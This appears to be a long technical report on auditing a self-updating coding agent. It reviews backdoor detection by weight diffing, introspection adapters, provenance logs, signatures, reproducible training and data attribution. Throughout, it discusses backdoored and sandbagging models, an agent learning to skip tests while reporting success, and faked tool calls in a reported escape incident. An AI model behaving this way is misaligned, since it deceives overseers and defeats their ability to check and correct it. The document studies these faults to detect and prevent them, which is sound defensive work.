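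Bulut designed the page around the main backdoor and concludes that the page works for rules that replace one whole token with another. The disabled error check most resembles the coding agent's fault, since in both the model leaves out a safeguard and continues. The reviewer missed the disabled check every time, although eight updates are too few to be conclusive.

The reviewer flagged 15 of 16 updates when poisoned examples made up 22% of the training data, 14 of 15 when they made up 11%, and 11 of 16 when they made up 4%. A distinctive word can therefore remain visible even when only one example in 25 contains it.

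Most of this accuracy comes from the information on the page rather than from the language model's reading of it. Bulut also wrote a simple script that looks for a new word in a web address. With a threshold fixed in advance, the script caught 40 of the 47 bad updates, as the language model did, but it flagged 26 clean updates where the model flagged 7. Over all the main comparisons, the average of accuracy on good updates and accuracy on bad ones was 92.8% for the language model and 88.8% for the script, a gap that could be due to chance.

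Running the model gave better results than reading its weights. The old and new versions each processed the six example tasks with their reference answers, without the secret phrase. A script listed the tokens that the update had made at least twice as likely, and the same reviewer read the list and flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored updates. The backdoor was detectable without the secret phrase because the update had also raised the probability of "Invalid" on ordinary tasks, though it stayed low enough that the generated code would usually have looked normal. The check takes only twelve passes through a model, so an operator who can run both versions has little reason to skip it.

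When bad updates are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate is low. If one update in 100 contained such a backdoor, a reviewer with Bulut's rates would flag an average of 0.85 bad updates and 2.2 clean ones per 100, so nearly three out of four alarms would be false. Bulut did not test attackers who know the method. A smaller language model that read the same pages flagged nothing.

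### Reading adapters

The reviewer flagged none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters from the weight page, but flagged 41 of them from the comparison of outputs, so the adapters had learned the redirect.

The design of the page is much of the reason. Bulut's adapters changed only the attention matrices, which control how the model combines information from different positions in the text. They left the last feed-forward block unchanged, so the answer-token table was empty. The directions table listed a form of "invalid" for only 7 of the 48, and the reviewer flagged none of those. The company's nightly adapters would also leave the answer-token table empty if they changed only attention matrices.

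Other research shows that adapter weights do contain information that can be read, at least by a program trained to read them. Han and colleagues decompose each adapter with the shortcut described above and feed the parts to a network trained on many labelled adapters. For language models, the network was better at predicting how well an adapter would perform than at identifying what it had learned. Its predictions of adapted models' scores on a science test were off by 0.32 percentage points on average. It was much weaker at recognising which emotions had been in an adapter's training data, with an AUC of 0.61. AUC is the probability that the network scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For adapters of an image generator trained on faces, the AUC for facial attributes was 0.90.

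Paul (2026) reports better results on a smaller scale in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*. He made 38 adapters for a Llama model with 3 billion weights and summarised each by its singular values and main directions. He trained some on human preferences with the labels reversed, so that the model learned to prefer either harmful or unhelpful answers. A simple classifier distinguished these adapters from healthy ones, and the two kinds from each other, with an AUC of 1.00.

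Several features of the experiment weaken that figure. The healthy adapters were trained to imitate good answers and the faulty ones were trained on comparisons between pairs of answers, so the classifier may have detected the training method rather than the fault. The comparison between harmful and unhelpful adapters avoids this problem, but its test set had only five adapters. All the adapters trained on reversed preferences shared one random seed, and those with the same goal differed mainly in how long they were trained, so the test adapters probably resembled those used to train the classifier.

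Paul also tried the classifier on adapters that he had computed directly from activation differences, without training. The AUC was 0.00, which means the classifier rated every one of these as healthier than every adapter trained on reversed preferences, even though the computed adapters were too damaged to write coherent text.

A company that uses the same training recipe every night has an advantage over someone inspecting strangers' adapters, because it can compare each new adapter with its own earlier ones. Thirty nights produce 30 unlabeled examples, though, and if the habit of skipping tests grew a little every night, all 30 contain some of it. To get clean references, the company would have to train adapters on session records that someone has checked, and make a new set whenever the recipe changed.

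### Planted changes and real updates

Nearly all the success rates above come from tests on changes that researchers planted, which is the only way to know the right answer in advance. But a planted change usually has a clear theme or a distinctive word, and habits that agents pick up from their own work may have neither.

The evidence from real training is more limited. Zhong and Raghunathan's search found a tendency to use emoji in Qwen, which its maker had trained for general use. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that Anthropic used model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to follow how it came to recognise tests during training. Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a Llama model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1, and the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". That case is the closest to consolidation, because one model learned from another's records. But it was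 a single large round of training that changed the model's whole manner, which is much easier to detect than the change from one night's training in a coding agent.

None of these groups tried its method on an agent that trains repeatedly on its own session records. Studies of repeated consolidation have measured memory, but an agent could do well on their measures and still have learned to skip its tests. *EVAF* (2026) describes a test that measures how well a model predicts new material before and after each consolidation into a LoRA adapter. It does the same for older material to check for forgetting. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) tests a model that learns six tasks in sequence. After the sixth task, the model retained 84.9% of what it had learned on the first if it rehearsed old material, and 16.7% if it did not.

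The company could close part of this gap by running its own experiment. It would take checked session records from before the audit and edit a tenth of them so that the agent reports success without running the tests. It would then train one copy of version 0 on the edited records and another on the originals, for several nights each. Finally, it would apply every method to both copies.

An auditor should judge each copy alone, without knowing that one of the two is faulty. In Bulut's earlier trials, a language model that could analyse the weights with its own code picked out the backdoored model in all 17 pairs, but flagged only 2 of 17 when it judged the models one at a time.

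## Training a model to describe its own update

Someone still has to interpret a list of raised tokens, and Bulut's reviewer did well only when the change left a distinctive word. Another approach is to have the updated model describe what changed, but asking it is not enough. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, found that Llama 3.3 70B gave unreliable answers to yes/no questions about its own objectives and training, both in its ordinary form and after training with a hidden objective. Researchers have therefore begun to train models to answer such questions.

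### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, proposed a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning:

1. Choose a base model and several thousand labels, such as "Harry Potter".
2. For each label, have another language model write answers that fit it, and fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on them.
3. Attach the same extra LoRA adapter to each copy and ask what the copy was trained on. Train only this reporting adapter, so that each copy's answer moves closer to its label.
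4. Attach the finished adapter to a new fine-tune of the same base model and ask the same question.

Let $M_i$ be one of $n$ copies, $y_i$ its label, $q$ the question and $A$ the reporting adapter. Training minimises

$$L(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q)$$

where $M_i \oplus A$ is the copy with the adapter attached. If two copies give their correct labels probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is (0.69 + 2.30)/2 = 1.50. It falls to zero when both probabilities reach 1. Every copy gets the same question, so the adapter can produce different answers only by using differences between the copies' weights.

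Goel and colleagues tested the method in two settings. In the first, each of 4,760 copies had a hidden topic and a secret code. If a message began with the code, the copy worked references to the topic into its answer, and otherwise it behaved normally. In the second, each of 8,860 copies learned from 100 invented news stories that expanded on one headline without stating it, and the adapter had to produce the headline. The researchers kept 100 copies in each setting for testing. A language model scored the answers from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical to the label).

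| Task | Source of the answer | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden topic | Direct question | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Hidden topic | Guess from 20 ordinary answers | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| Hidden topic | Same, with the secret code | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| Hidden topic | Reporting adapter | 4.76 | 4.82 |
| Headline | Direct question | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Headline | Guess from 20 answers about training | 1.98 | 2.25 |
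| Headline | Summary of a story the copy writes | 3.65 | 4.11 |
| Headline | Reporting adapter | 4.22 | 4.56 |

The adapter did about as well on hidden topics as a questioner who already had the secret code. Although it was trained only on rank-1 updates, it also worked on rank-16 updates like the coding agent's, with scores of 4.72 and 4.88. When training had changed all of the copies' weights, the score fell to 2.75 for Qwen3-4B but only to 4.58 for Gemma3-4B.

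The method failed in two other ways. Adapters trained on topics were nearly useless for headlines, with scores of 1.25 and 1.08, and adapters trained on headlines were nearly useless for topics. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of 100 codes right in any of five models. They suggest that a trigger may be harder to recover than a behaviour, just as it can be easy to see what a program might print but hard to find the input that makes it do so.

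An auditor could instead train a separate model to read the weights. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) did this for toy networks of about 2,000 weights. The separate model detected 94% of networks with one kind of backdoor but also flagged 20% of clean ones. It has to work out what the weights would do, whereas an updated model with an adapter attached can run them.

*From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on adapters made from skill documents, which are written instructions for a type of task. A writer that ran the adapted model recovered 39% to 44% of the key instructions, while the best writer that only read the weights recovered 22%.

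### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome the lack of transfer with a larger model and more varied training. They made 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories, including behaviours with a trigger, rare quirks, harmful roles, and "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on certain questions). Most experiments used Llama 3.3 70B.

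A second stage of training aims to reduce invented reports. The adapter produces reports on models held back from the first stage, and another language model scores each report from 1 to 10. Training then raises the probability of reports that score 7 or higher relative to reports that score at least two points lower.

The researchers tested the adapter on models unlike those in its training set:

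- **AuditBench:** These 56 models have concerning behaviours and extra training to deny them. An investigating agent that could make ten guesses per model identified the behaviour in 59% of cases with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.
- **Reward-model biases:** Like the large Llama model in the Diff Mining test, this one hid 52 learned beliefs about reward models. Over 100 questions, the adapter brought out 16 of the 52, while the model alone admitted to two. No answer stated the overall aim of scoring well with reward models.
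- **Coded requests:** Nine models complied with harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter's reports revealed the compliance at least once for seven of them but never mentioned the cipher.

Performance falls sharply outside the training categories. An adapter for Qwen3-14B trained on seven categories of behaviour correctly reported new behaviours from those categories 64.4% of the time. On AuditBench, it was correct about 10% of the time, no better than an adapter trained on five categories.

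### Comparing the base model with the update

Nearly all of these behaviours were planted deliberately. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, looked for side effects in 213 adapters that people had trained for their own purposes and posted on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They gave the base and adapted models 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, scored compliance from 1 to 5, and labelled each adapted model safer, riskier or unchanged in each category. A shift of at least 0.08 points in the average score counted as a change.

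They also designed a new reporting adapter, the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA). Let $x$ be the input to a layer, $W_0$ the layer's old weights and $\Delta h$ what the update adds to its output. An ordinary reporting adapter adds a third term:

$$h = W_0x + \Delta h + BAx$$

This term depends only on $x$, so the adapter cannot process the update's contribution separately. DAIA takes the old output and the update's contribution as two inputs:

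$$h = W_0x + B\begin{bmatrix}A_1\,\text{norm}(W_0x)\\ A_2\,\text{norm}(\Delta h)\end{bmatrix}$$

The brackets stack two short vectors into one, and "norm" rescales each input. The company merges its nightly adapters, so it would have to recover the weight difference before using DAIA.

DAIA trained on nine of the 13 categories. The table shows the percentage of correct labels for Qwen3-14B (before the slash) and Gemma3-12B (after it). A probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations.

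| Test | Always the most common label | Probe | Ordinary adapter | DAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 64.6 / 53.7 | 66.4 / 50.9 | 71.6 / 52.7 | 72.6 / 60.6 |
| Familiar models, new categories | 43.7 / 45.0 | 64.8 / 64.7 | 62.1 / 60.9 | 66.9 / 61.2 |
| New models, new categories | 48.4 / 51.0 | 45.0 / 47.1 | 47.0 / 43.6 | 56.3 / 51.9 |

The test in the bottom row is the closest to a nightly audit for an unforeseen fault. DAIA beat always giving the same answer there by eight points on one model and by one point on the other. The test set was also small, about a tenth of the 213 adapters.

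DAIA's longer written reports scored better than the ordinary adapter's in all six comparisons. However, the same language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote the reference reports and judged the results.

### Reasons to trust or doubt a report

An auditor who trusts such a report makes three assumptions:

1. The update leaves a trace in the model that a small adapter can turn into words.
2. The adapter reads this trace and does not merely repeat answers that were common in its own training.
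3. It can do the same for changes that nobody planned.

There is good evidence that a deliberately planted change leaves a readable trace. Shenoy and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter on a single layer reached 69% of the full adapter's performance. They also found that in a model trained to put a caution label on every sentence, related words ranked highly in the logit lens at some layers even without a reporting adapter, then dropped in rank before the output.

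An agent's lessons may be much harder to recover. Swadha and colleagues got their best results from adapters that had stored the document's text during training. When an adapter had learned only to answer as if the document were in its context, trained writers recovered 1% to 2% of the instructions. Consolidation by distillation trains a model in the same way.

A researcher can test whether a writer is guessing by giving it the wrong update. When Swadha and colleagues attached another skill's adapter, their successful writers' scores fell to between 1.3% and 1.5%. But one writer that worked from encoded weights scored 22.7% with the right adapter and 22.5% with the wrong one, so its documents, though plausible, depended very little on the update.

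Introspection adapters also describe behaviours that a model doesn't have. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested one on eight fine-tuned models, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. They asked 100 questions five times each and counted a hit if any of the five answers described the behaviour. The hit rate was 100% for a model that inserted French phrases and 0% for one that switched to French entirely. At least 99% of the answers for the second model described an invented behaviour, as did 59% of answers across all eight models.

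Shenoy and colleagues report that the adapter tends to name behaviours from its training set when a model has none of them. Adding models with harmless roles to that set lowered the share of correct reports on one group of AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%.

Kutsyk and Zieliński reduced the share of invented behaviours to 29% by training a new adapter for each audited model. They computed a direction by subtracting the model's average activation on ordinary prompts from its average activation on its training prompts. The adapter learned to keep the model's activations close to this direction while the model answered questions about itself. In one model, the hit rate was at most 8% until the model had learned its hidden behaviour and above 50% afterwards, so the reports did not simply repeat the training data. For the coding agent, the ordinary prompts should come from older programming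 sessions, or the direction will mostly represent programming.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a more general objection, although it did not test trained reporters. It shows that a model can seem to predict its own activations when the answer is already clear from the input. Goel and colleagues' design rules this out because every copy gets the same question. But Yoshida and colleagues' questions name a safety category, so an adapter could learn the usual answer for each familiar category.

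Singh and colleagues also argue that real introspection requires a model to represent its own internal states. An auditor doesn't need this, because an accurate warning is useful however the model produces it. An auditor would still benefit from knowing when a report draws on the same computation as the behaviour it describes. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that the computations behind the report and the behaviour overlapped more in models that reported their learned preferences accurately, but only in a restricted setting.

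The evidence that models can learn to describe unplanned changes is the weakest, since it comes mainly from DAIA's small gains. Even for a planted behaviour, success can depend on the training recipe. When Kutsyk and Zieliński used different LoRA settings to retrain the model that inserted French phrases, the introspection adapter's hit rate fell from 100% to 10%. They tested only models fine-tuned on examples, whereas Cursor's Composer learns from rewards.

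### A harmless fact and a hidden trigger

Suppose one night's update teaches the coding agent two things. It learns the new name of the company's test server, which many of the records mention. It also learns to skip the tests whenever a task mentions a particular customer, because a few of the records come from urgent tasks for that customer.

The company attaches an introspection adapter to the new version and asks it 100 questions. Most of the relevant answers would probably be about the server. When Shenoy and colleagues tested a sandbagging model with added distractor behaviours, the adapter often reported the distractors alongside the sandbagging or instead of it. Suppose six answers state that the agent skips the tests "when the task is short". The behaviour is right but the condition is wrong, an error that Kutsyk and Zieliński found to be common even in otherwise correct reports.

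Those six answers mean little until the company knows how often the adapter makes the same claim about clean updates. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter claimed sandbagging in 33.0% of answers about two models that sandbagged and in 15.8% of answers about similar models that did not. At those rates, one such claim multiplies the odds of a fault by 33.0/15.8 = 2.1. If one update in 100 has the fault, the claim raises the probability from 1% to only about 2%. Repeating the question helps less than it seems to, because the adapter often invents the same behaviour again. The company should run the adapter on updates made from checked records and compare how often it makes the claim about those updates and about the one being audited.

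If the claim is more common for the new version, the company has a specific behaviour to test but still has to find the trigger. Suppose it has 50 customers and runs three tasks with each customer's name inserted. That takes 150 tasks, compared with the 2,995 calculated earlier for a random search. If the agent otherwise skips the tests 10% of the time, the chance that it skips them in all three tasks for an unaffected customer is 0.1³ = 0.001, so the affected customer would stand out. This method works only if someone thinks to vary the customer's name.

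Even if all 100 answers had been about the server, the company could not conclude that nothing else had changed. The model with 52 reward-model biases also answered 100 questions, and its answers never mentioned 36 of the biases. Goel and colleagues' adapter names one topic per model because every model it was trained on had exactly one. DAIA can answer "unchanged", but only about the category it is asked about.

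## Recording how each update was made

Behavioural tests, weight differences and self-reports all examine the model after training. Because the company runs the training, it can also record what it did each night. This provenance record lists the data, code, settings, parent version and approvals for each update.

A provenance record alone is not enough for attribution, which means finding the session records that caused a change in behaviour. For example, the provenance record for one night can show that 40 of the 400 session records contain reports without tests. Those 40 are candidates for causal tracing, which is needed to determine whether they made the agent skip tests more often.

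### What the record contains

The table shows what the company could have recorded for its third update. Strings such as 9f41… are shortened hashes, which identify the exact contents of a file.

| Item | Entry for update 3 | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent version | Version 2, 9f41… | The same adapter acts differently on another version |
| Session records | 400 IDs in training order, 52d8… | A different order gives different weights |
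| Filters | Filter 14; removed passwords, dropped no records | A filter can hide or favour a behaviour |
| Generated training data | 38 lessons written by version 2, a6b0… | The model would write different lessons next time |
| Reward code | Judge 7, its instructions and all its scores | A later judge may score the same work differently |
| Optimiser state | Fresh at step 1; saved after step 25 | It affects the size and direction of each step |
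| Settings and seeds | Rank 16, learning rate 0.0001, 16 records per step, seed 48213 | A rerun needs the same steps and random choices |
| Environment | GPU type; versions of driver, compiler and libraries | Other hardware or software rounds numbers differently |
| Result | Adapter 3, e19c…; version 3, c07e… | An auditor can check a rerun or isolate this update |
| Test results | Ran the tests in 177 of 200 fixed cases; version 0 did in 180 | Later auditors can see what the approver knew |
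| Brief | Use the new logging library | It separates intended changes from unrequested ones |
| Approver | Name, time and release rule | Somebody can explain the decision |

The optimiser is the program that turns errors into weight changes. A common one, AdamW, keeps running averages from earlier steps, so two models with identical weights but different averages will have different weights after the next step. The company therefore has to save the averages with each version, unless it resets them every night, in which case it only has to record the reset.

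The record should also include discarded data. Cursor's Composer learned to make invalid tool calls because Cursor threw away the training examples that contained them. A list of the examples used in training would have left out the ones that explained the problem. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) also recommends recording the selection behind each change, because repeatedly preferring whatever worked locally can add up to drift.

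An auditor cannot split the sum of the 30 merged updates, but storing each night's adapters keeps the updates separate. If the agent has 200 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, each with a rank-16 adapter, one night's adapters contain 200 × 131,072 = 26.2 million numbers. At two bytes each, that is 52 megabytes a night, or 1.6 gigabytes a month. The training log is smaller still. In the exact-replay tests in *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025), the log of record IDs, seeds, learning rates and step boundaries took up 0.02% to 0.2% as much space as one saved model with its optimiser state.

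### Adapters with the wrong parent

A wrong entry for the parent version can do a lot of damage. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) checked whether public adapters on Hugging Face named exactly the model under test in their configuration files and changed the weights by more than a trivial amount. Of 80 sampled adapters, half found by searching for Llama 3.1 and half for Mistral 7B, six (7.5%) passed both checks. Among the 62 that loaded, 41 named a different base model and 11 barely changed the weights.

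The 7.5% figure describes what happens to someone who picks adapters from search results without checking them, not how many adapters are defective. All 40 adapters in the Mistral half failed, mostly because they were made for version 0.1 or 0.2 and the researchers were checking for 0.3. Such an adapter may work well on the version it was made for.

Llama 3.1 8B solved 70.7% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark. After the researchers merged in four adapters that they had not yet checked, it solved 49.1%. When they replaced the two adapters that failed the checks, it solved 61.5%, so the apparent damage from merging shrank by 12.4 percentage points.

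One adapter accounted for nearly all of this. Its public page described it as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3. When the researchers added only this adapter to the four sound ones, the score fell from 61.5% to 38.1%. The other rejected adapter changed almost nothing, and adding only that one left the score at 61.2%.

Comparing two names exposed the adapter with the wrong base, but a behavioural test with ten short prompts did not, because the adapter affected the next token about as much as the sound adapters did. The company would make the same kind of mistake if it trained adapter 18 on version 17 and then merged it into version 16. Names can be wrong too, so the merging software should also compare the parent's hash and stop if it does not match. Neither check can detect an adapter that fits its base and teaches it something harmful, as Aharon and colleagues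 acknowledge.

### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a hash of 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing one letter in a session record gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. An auditor who kept the hash can therefore check later whether the file has changed.

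A digital signature connects a file to a signer. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Sigstore, a set of signing tools, computes a short hash of the content and signs the hash (*Sentry*, 2025).

An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. One way to build it is to include the previous hash in each new one:

$$h_n = H(\text{entry}_n,\ h_{n-1})$$

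If somebody alters entry 3 after night 30, $h_3$ changes, and so do the 27 hashes after it. But the company could recompute all of them without telling anyone. Abdullah X notes that hashes do not bind an operator who controls both the file and its recorded hash. The company should therefore send each night's latest hash to an outside auditor or a public log. One such log is Sigstore's Rekor, which *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) describes as an append-only ledger of signing events.

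Some model makers already sign their releases. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue using a format that covers the hash of every file. Users still have to set up the signature check when they download a model.

These tools protect a record from later changes, but they cannot guarantee that it is true. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out that a valid signature shows who signed the content but not whether the content is accurate or complete. If the company omits ten session records from its list before signing, every hash and signature will still be valid.

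An agent may also falsify its own session records. Kainan and Hershman cite a review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped their isolation during security tests. The review found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Software outside the agent's reach should therefore log the messages and tool results. Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, propose a system of this kind for code changes. It stores the session logs separately and signs a statement that links their hashes to the resulting code change. The same format could link session logs to a new version of a model. Their paper describes the design but reports no results from using it.

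A signature on one file does not cover another file made from it. Many people run quantised models, whose weights a publisher has compressed to fewer bits. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of such models to see whether an outsider could rebuild a file from the published information. None provided enough information to do this, because none recorded the full build environment.

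In a trial with four of the collections, the researchers reproduced none of the main 4-bit files from the published information alone. After adding two missing details (a compiler setting for rounding and, for some models, the compression recipe for each matrix), they rebuilt seven of eight target files bit for bit on one type of processor. If the company compresses its agent each morning before the engineers use it, its log has to cover that step too.

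### Why a rerun can give different weights

Even with a complete record, a second training run may not give the same weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a machine keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 after the first addition and again after the second, ending at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds it to 101. A GPU splits long sums into many parts, and the order in which it combines them can depend on the hardware, the software and the number of examples it processes together.

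Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, measured the effect on a model with 30 billion weights. Reinforcement learning normally uses one program to generate text and another to train on it, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Two runs of a single program with identical settings differed 95% to 97% as much as the two programs did. They then removed all such variation and changed one number at one token by the smallest possible amount. On later tokens, the difference grew to between 69% and 91% of the original gap between the two programs. One reason is that this model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its parts, and a tiny rounding difference can change which parts it uses (*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, 2025).

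In reinforcement learning, a small difference can also change a sampled token, and then the rest of the session. To repeat such an update, the company needs the sessions and scores from the original run, because generating new ones would produce different training data.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that an approximate match between a rerun and the original cannot rule out undisclosed data, because a few training examples can be enough to add a backdoor. Exact comparison also helps to locate bugs and hardware faults that silently corrupt long training runs, which is how *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) uses it.

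### Making training repeatable

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, which means getting the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, which means getting it on different hardware too. Determinism is much easier to achieve. PyTorch, a common library for training models, has a deterministic mode, but *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that this mode guarantees identical results only within one release on one platform.

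For a small nightly update, that may be enough. Abdullah X fixed the software, the GPU type and every random seed, then repeated training runs from their logs on a single GPU. All 2,775,208,960 weights of one model matched, and so did the optimiser state. The company could do the same if its adapter training fits on one GPU and it keeps a machine with the old software. The test did not cover training on several GPUs. The original and repeated runs also shared most of their code, so a bug in that code could affect both without causing a mismatch.

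Large models need many GPUs, and Zhu and colleagues calculate that earlier methods for making those GPUs agree exactly could reduce training speed by up to 91%. Their system, UNIMATCH, took between 0.98 and 1.04 times as long per step as the ordinary software. It guarantees identical token probabilities during generation and training, but it does not guarantee identical weights, because some gradients still depend on how the trainer divides its work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports deterministic low-level programs for every stage of training and use, with minimal loss of speed.

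Donaghy and colleagues went further with Open-1B, a model of 1.6 billion weights whose training people can check on different kinds of hardware. They fixed the order of the training data and the order of addition in every sum, and published a hash for each training step. Anyone can replay a step on one ordinary machine and compare the result with the published hash. Replaying the whole run on one such machine would be infeasible, so they propose that many auditors each check a few steps.

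The method made training take about five times as long as usual. That is a serious obstacle for a model trained from scratch over a month. But if the coding agent's nightly training normally takes 40 minutes, it would take three hours and 20 minutes and still finish by morning.

### Proving a training run to an outsider

A customer may want evidence that does not depend on trusting the company. That evidence has to come from the training run itself, because it is hard to get afterwards. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) notes that statistical tests on a finished model cannot reliably confirm or refute that training used a particular record.

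In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) add a checking program to the training run. At every step, the program stores fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser state and the data in a signed chain. It also replays a random 1% of the steps to check whether the declared training procedure gives the recorded result. A verifier can later check whether a given piece of data was part of the run or, with access to all the declared data, whether it was absent. On models with up to 2 billion weights, the program made training take at most 19% longer.

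Random checks suit long runs better than short ones. If the program replays each step with probability 0.01, a run must contain 299 false steps before the chance of replaying at least one exceeds 95%. The coding agent's update has only 25 steps, so even if all were false, the chance of detecting the fraud would be only 22%. The company should replay every step, which only doubles the computation for this short run. The practical version of the method also assumes that the trainer cannot imitate or modify the checking program, even though the program runs on the trainer's own computers.

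A zero-knowledge proof avoids that assumption by proving mathematically that a computation took place as described, without revealing the private data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a scheme called ZkAudit, in which a developer publishes commitments that fix the contents of its data and weights without disclosing them. The developer then proves that training on the data produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions about either.

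Proofs of training are still slow to produce, because training takes many steps and each depends on the one before. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per step for a model with 10 million weights. They consider such methods too slow to be practical for language models. It is cheaper for a company with one shared agent to let an independent auditor rerun any update under a confidentiality agreement.

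### Keeping records and deleting them

Repeating an update requires the original session records, which may contain customers' names, private messages and passwords that a filter missed. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. Suppose a customer makes a valid request that covers three of the 400 records behind update 3. The company may break the law if it keeps those records for the auditor, but if it deletes them, nobody can reproduce version 3 exactly.

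Abdullah X offers a partial solution. The company deletes the content of the three records but keeps their places in the training order. When it repeats the update, it fills those places with dummy text that contributes nothing to training. The other 397 records keep their positions, seeds and learning rates. In a test with a Llama model of about 1.5 billion weights, this method removed 400 of 4,000 examples. The result matched, bit for bit, a run in which all the data were present but the 400 examples had no effect.

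The repeated run shows what the update would have produced without the deleted records, but it does not reproduce the version that engineers used. To keep evidence about that version, the company could have an auditor replay each update soon after training and sign the result. The signed statement would outlast the records, but a later auditor would have to trust it.

Nobody can remove an entry from an append-only log without breaking the chain, so the log should contain hashes and IDs, never the text of a session. Even these can identify a person. An ID may include a customer's name, and somebody could hash likely email addresses and look for a match. Abdullah X suggests keyed pseudonymous markers, which outsiders cannot compute without a secret key. The company could also encrypt each session record with a separate key and destroy that key when it has to delete the record, which makes backup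 copies unreadable too.

Deletion also has to cover text derived from a session, such as a written lesson that repeats a customer's name. The provenance record shows which lessons came from which session, so the company can find them. Deleting a record does not remove what the weights learned from it. Removing that calls for retraining or unlearning.

### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations where a system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and let the organisations that use it monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database, the logs must record at least the times of each use, the database searched,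 the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

These duties concern a system's operation. Article 12 does not require a list of the session records used in each update, their order, the random seeds or the optimiser state. Providers must give a general description of training data and methods in the technical documentation required by Article 11, which Article 18 requires them to keep for ten years. Under Article 19, they must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, set a different period.

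The provider of a high-risk agent, such as one that ranks job applicants, could keep records for the six-month minimum and still lose the evidence an audit needs. If the agent is updated nightly and learned a bad habit seven months ago, it has had about 210 updates since then, and the provider might already have deleted the session records used in the update that introduced the habit.

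## Finding which experience caused a behaviour

A session record caused a behaviour if the agent would have acted differently without that record in its training data. To test this, an auditor can retrain the model without the record and compare how the two models behave, or estimate how the retrained model would behave.

### Leaving a record out

Let $D$ be the set of records in an update, $A(D)$ the model that training on them produces, and $\varphi$ a number that measures the behaviour, such as how often the agent skips the tests. The leave-one-out effect of record $z$ is

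$$\Delta(z) = \varphi\big(A(D)\big) - \varphi\big(A(D \setminus \{z\})\big)$$

where $D \setminus \{z\}$ is the same set without $z$. If a version skips the tests in 12% of tasks, and the same version trained without $z$ skips them in 11%, the effect of $z$ is one percentage point.

To calculate this for every record in one night's update, the company would have to retrain 400 times, which would take 11 days at 40 minutes each. To measure effects as small as one point, the company should calculate $\varphi$ from the model's probabilities at fixed positions in old sessions.

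Retraining on the same records with a different random seed gives a different model. This randomness makes it easy to confuse a record's average effect on models trained in a certain way with its effect on one particular model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) separates the two. An audit of one version is concerned with the effect on that particular model, so every retraining has to repeat the original record order and seeds from the training log.

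### Estimating the effect without retraining

Suppose training multiplies the loss on record $z_i$ by a factor $w_i$. Normally every factor is 1, and setting $w_i$ to 0 leaves the record out. The influence function is the rate at which $\varphi$ changes with $w_i$, and it serves as an estimate of $\Delta(z_i)$:

$$\Delta(z_i) \approx \frac{d\varphi}{dw_i} = -\nabla\varphi(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(\theta, z_i)$$

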